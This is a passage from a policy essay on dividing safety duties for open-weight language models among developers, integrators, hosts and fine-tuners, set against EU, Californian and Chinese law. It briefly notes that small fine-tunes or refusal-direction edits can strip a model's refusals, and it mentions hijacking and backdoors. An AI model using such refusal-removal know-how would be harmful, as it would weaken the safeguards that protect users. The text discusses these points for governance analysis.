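A large technology company can do almost everything short of repeating the original pretraining. Microsoft's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 shows that such a company can change a model with hundreds of billions of weights. A company of this size can also train its own filters and employ full-time red teamers. Nahar and colleagues' figures suggest that its main difficulty may be getting good testing methods to every product team.

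A funded start-up can rent eight GPUs for a day, which is enough to train and repair adapters for models with up to about 70 billion weights. A few capable engineers could also build a regression test and fine-tune a small filter on the company's own examples. Most start-ups could not retrain K3 or test thoroughly in ten languages. Writing a good set of test questions is probably the best use of the start-up's time, because it can reuse them on the next model, whereas it may have to redo a repair.

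A small firm or public agency has fewer options. Suppose a town council wants an assistant to answer questions about housing benefit, and nobody on its staff has ever fine-tuned a model. Its safest course is to leave the weights alone, which avoids the damage that fine-tuning does to refusals. It can rent a recent instruct model, put its rules in the system prompt and let the assistant look up the official guidance. It can also switch on the host's filters and deny the assistant access to case files.

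If the council buys a fine-tuned product instead, it can ask the supplier for safety results on both the exact version it will receive and the original instruct model. It could hire an outside firm to try to make the assistant fail before launch. Its benefits officers can write a hundred realistic questions and check the answers. A test that small will catch only common failures, but the officers are better able than most AI specialists to notice when the assistant gives a claimant the wrong advice.

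## How is responsibility divided, and how should it be?

Integrators are legally responsible for most of what their products do, but the law often doesn't require upstream developers to tell them much about the underlying models. This division works for harms that depend on the product, such as an assistant with too much access to customer records. It works less well for hazardous knowledge, which an integrator can't remove from other people's copies of the model, and for hidden flaws, which an integrator often can't find.

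### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Among the rules for systems, the heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. These providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

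The furniture retailer's delivery assistant would probably not be high-risk, but it would become so if the retailer used it to rank job applicants in the EU. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a similar case. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system, writes a prompt that ranks CVs against a job description, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), a company takes over the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. An integrator that starts from downloaded weights builds the system itself, so it usually becomes the provider directly.

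The boundary is less clear when HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow duties, gave the series support or input, but the concern is reasonable.

When a company takes over as provider, the original provider must still help it. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

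A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model. The rule exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. A small firm that has only downloaded a Qwen checkpoint has no obvious way to get Alibaba to negotiate such an agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, breaches of either cooperation rule can now lead to fines.

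Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits companies from supplying systems whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The law's preamble mentions data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards, and makes allowance for the limits open-source developers face in correcting misuse. An integrator that builds an image generator on open weights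 therefore needs working safeguards, whatever the upstream developer did.

### Repairs that trigger a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a safety repair to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment. This applies if the repair is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. CERRE's list of changes that could alter a system's risks includes fine-tuning, unlearning, new system prompts and adjustments to filters or safety thresholds.

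A company with a recruitment tool would therefore benefit from describing its planned retraining, repairs and regression tests in the first assessment. General EU product guidance lets companies skip repeat tests for aspects that a change did not affect. That exception may not help much with fine-tuning, because training on one subject can alter a model's behaviour on others. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for Commission guidance on which updates count as routine.

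Assessing each system separately can also miss a problem. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm levels on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second.

The transition rules may discourage some repairs. For high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly, so a company could put off a useful repair to avoid them. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

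### What model developers must document

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give integrators information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, including the duty to prepare information for integrators, which the retailer would find most useful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemption by saying that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. That argument is weak where safety is concerned, because the retailer can't learn from the weights which jailbreaks worked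 in the developer's tests.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* confirms. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The largest open-weight models may well be in this group, but the small models that most integrators can afford to tune are not.

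### The one-third threshold

A company that modifies a model may become a model provider itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle when this happens, so the Commission's guidelines propose a test. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the modifier's training compute as an indicator of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the compute the original developer used.

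A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the retailer tunes a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens, and that the upstream developer trained it on 15 trillion.

Retailer: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Upstream developer: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

The threshold, one third of the developer's total, is about 2 × 10²³ operations, some 50,000 times what the retailer's tuning requires. Because the number of weights cancels out, a company tuning a model of any size would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A graphics card that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the retailer's tuning in about three hours but would take almost 17 years to reach that point.

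If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, and the retailer's compute is still about 8,000 times below it.

The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its compute test and calls the test forward-looking. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and a relative threshold because it treats large and small models alike. The one-third threshold is not formally a hard limit. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment of what counts as a significant change. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they pass the threshold, so a company below it can expect not to be treated as a provider,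 although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

### What the threshold misses

The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much safety it loses. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on 100 ordinary examples undid most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. If each example had 100 tokens, one pass through them would use about one 500-millionth of the threshold compute for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Editing out a refusal direction or giving an agent a dangerous tool requires no training.

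Large improvements can stay below the threshold too. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples to make MAI-DS-R1. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the total was about 0.9 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion. The retraining would then have been less than one five-thousandth of the threshold, though it changed the model's behaviour substantially.

The rule also does not account for who did what along the chain. The software firm's fine-tuning and the retailer's adapter could each weaken refusals without making either company a model provider. The upstream developer remains responsible for the model it released but has no duty to test what the two companies made from it.

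Lowering the threshold alone would not solve this. The European Commission limits a modifier's duties to its own modification, and for most models these duties are documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data. The retailer would have more paperwork but would still not have to check whether its assistant refuses harmful requests. A rule meant to address the loss of safety would have to depend on a test of the model's behaviour.

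### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The European Commission states that its AI Act guidelines don't apply to liability, so the one-third threshold doesn't protect an integrator from these claims.

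A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer when it supplies the modified product. Where product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A short training run that removes a model's refusals could meet that test.

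The modifier can defend itself by proving that the damage came from a part its change did not affect. That might be easy with a car, but with a language model, the retailer would have to show that its adapter played no role in a harmful answer. This would be much easier if it had kept test results for the original model.

Suppose the assistant tells a customer to relight a leaking gas heater, and the customer is hurt. The customer could try to sue the retailer as the product's manufacturer. The customer could also try to sue the upstream developer, but the directive excludes free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. It is unclear how courts would treat a company that gives its weights away but also sells a hosted version of the same model. If the exclusion applies, the retailer can still be liable for a defect in the free component.

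The claim might also fail because the directive does not treat information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether bad advice is a defect in the software or only information. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not discrimination by itself, so political slant and social bias are mostly outside it.

### California and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The retailer's tuning run is about 24 million times smaller than the compute threshold. SB 53 may give integrators more published information about a few very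 large models, but it doesn't cover what they should do with their own products.

AB 316, another California law that took effect the same month, applies much further down the supply chain. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The retailer could blame the software firm's fine-tuning, but it would need evidence. AB 316 creates no new duty to test a model, though a company that never tested would have less evidence to present in court.

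China's 2023 rules place the main duties on companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for the content their services generate. They must stop illegal content, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's weights takes on these duties, but the rules do little for a foreign company that downloads the same weights.

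In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes China's rules for services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. He adds that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to, even for Kimi K3.

### Licences and use policies

Developers can also set conditions in a licence. Many use the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model and supplies it "as is", without a warranty. If the model has a hidden flaw, the retailer will probably have no contractual claim against the developer. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let a company use such a disclaimer against an injured customer, so the licence can leave the retailer to bear the cost.

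Some licences come with a policy that forbids uses such as weapons development or fraud. The policy sets clear limits for law-abiding companies and gives the developer grounds to sue, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore it. Chae and colleagues found such policies for only about a fifth of the most-downloaded models.

EU law gives developers a reason to put few restrictions in their licences. A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone freely obtain, use, modify and share the model. The European Commission accepts conditions that require users to credit the developer or share derivatives on similar terms. A developer that forbids commercial use would lose the exemption, and one that bans a long list of uses might lose it too.

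### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy on 3 December 2026. Until then, the company had no public rule for deciding which models were too dangerous to release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the hosted service and the downloadable weights now need separate approvals. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

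| Tier | Model's ability in a risk area | Main conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, ethics committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, ethics committee approval |

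DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its own service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms. This is an improvement for integrators, who receive the model without those filters. Future model cards will state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it released the weights. The teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases.

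The policy leaves a lot to DeepSeek's judgement. It relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Testing the model with outside filters removed is also weaker than testing it after fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible, which is what someone determined to misuse the weights would do.

Comparing new models with existing ones could also let the danger from available models grow a lot over a series of releases, even if each adds only a little. Once a company releases an L2 model, that model becomes the new standard, and the next one of similar strength may face fewer checks.

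### Thinking Machines' staged releases

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, made a related proposal for releasing models in steps in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer might first offer monitored access over the internet, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and give vetted security teams early access. It would publish the weights only when the evidence from earlier steps supported doing so. At each point, it would choose the most open option the evidence allowed.

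The order matters because only the last step is irreversible. If customers found a serious flaw during hosted fine-tuning, the developer could still correct the model for everyone. Companies that defend computer networks would also have time to prepare. The company sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this order, but that doesn't make the order a bad one.

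Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst capabilities. The outside testers covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

That conclusion concerns the public, but a model that adds little to the dangerous knowledge already available can still be a risky choice for an integrator building an assistant that reads email. Without a written policy, Inkling 1T was the easiest model to hijack in Reflection AI's tests.

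### Duties on upstream developers

The argument for placing duties on the developer is that it can do the work once for everybody. If 1,000 integrators each spent 17 hours reading test answers, they would spend 17,000 hours in total, much of it on the same questions about the same model. The developer also knows what data it trained the model on and which tests the model failed. Only the developer can act in time on hazardous knowledge, by filtering the pretraining data or withholding the weights.

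A developer can't foresee that the retailer will connect the model to a refund tool, or that the software firm will train it on careless answers. Making the developer pay for every harm would therefore do little to prevent many of them. Unlimited liability would also probably end many open releases, because developers earn nothing from most downloads and can't supervise them. University groups and small companies would stop first. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, expertise could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI.

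This objection is good against unlimited liability but much weaker against a duty to test and disclose. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have voluntarily accepted forms of testing and still publish weights. Lawmakers could reserve the expensive tests for the most capable models and ask smaller developers for a short, standard set of results. The EU's open-source exemption does roughly the opposite for models below the systemic-risk level, because it waives the requirement to provide the information that integrators need.

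Many leading open-weight developers are in China, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how widely their models have spread. The EU rules formally apply to these developers. If an integrator brings a foreign model into the EU inside its product, the European Commission treats the foreign developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the integrator becomes the provider, which could leave a small firm responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

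A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU. Regulators have more influence over the businesses that distribute or use the model, and large customers can refuse a model that has no published tests. This pressure works best before release, because a developer can switch off a closed model but not weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the American government required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide.

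### Duties on integrators

The integrator is the best party to hold responsible for harms that depend on how a company uses a model. It decides whether the assistant can open customer records, which languages it serves and when an employee must approve a refund. Removing an unnecessary tool takes almost no effort, and the upstream developer can't do it. The integrator also has the logs and earns money from the product. An injured customer knows the integrator's name and can usually sue it in a local court.

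A town council that wants a housing-benefit assistant knows the benefit rules but can't inspect the model's training data or rule out a backdoor. The council couldn't meet a duty to guarantee that the model has no hidden flaws, and even Microsoft would find it difficult. Such a duty might lead small organisations to buy only from a few large suppliers, or to sign declarations they can't support.

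Duties based on what an integrator controls are easier to meet. The council could limit the assistant's access, keep records, test the finished service and switch it off when it fails. If the council changes the weights, it would be reasonable to make it compare the model before and after, because it has created a new risk and holds both versions. Most companies that can fine-tune a model can afford that comparison. The 2026 amendments to EU law already let small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for high-risk documentation, though they still have to provide the same level of protection.

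Being small is not a good reason to exempt an organisation from the duties altogether, because a wrong answer about benefits does the same damage to a claimant whether the council has five technical staff or none. An organisation that can't run even a basic test should probably use a tested product or leave the task to people.

### Duties on hosts

Hosts get less attention in the law than either of the other two. The AI Act has no separate category for them. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is the provider. A host may take on duties in another role, for example by building its own AI system, but running a model for customers does not clearly bring a full set of duties.

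Hosts can reasonably be asked to do more. A host can maintain one filter for thousands of customers and turn it on by default. It knows whether it has quantized the model, and it can tell customers before it makes a change. It may also notice one person sending parts of a harmful project through many accounts, which no single integrator would see. Many hosts are established companies with offices and assets that regulators can reach.

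Hosts usually don't know what a customer's product is for. A request to analyse malicious code may come from a criminal or from a company investigating a break-in, and a strict filter would obstruct both. Close monitoring would also expose confidential conversations, and privacy is one of the main reasons companies choose open-weight models.

Strict duties on hosts would also push some misuse onto private machines. This matters less for models as large as Kimi K3, which most people have to rent from a host. But small models run on a single consumer graphics card, so rules for hosts would hardly affect a person determined to misuse one.

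Hosts should at least disclose the exact version and precision they run, announce changes, offer a filter and act on clear evidence of serious misuse. They can do all of this without judging every customer's purpose. These steps would have helped users of Perplexity's quantized R1-1776, for instance.

### The company in the middle

The software firm that published the retailer's derivative is the easiest company to overlook because it is far below the EU's compute threshold, may have given the model away, and does not run the retailer's product. But only this firm knows what it added to the model, and it can measure the effect most easily because it already has both versions.

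Lawmakers could require any company that publishes a fine-tuned model commercially to release safety test results for both the derivative and the original, tested with the same prompts and settings. This duty would depend on publication rather than compute, so it would cover even a model fine-tuned on 100 examples. A small firm could run a basic set of tests in hours or days. The tests would not detect a well-hidden backdoor, and anonymous uploaders would ignore the requirement. But model-sharing sites could mark derivatives that have no results, and the retailer could choose a different model.
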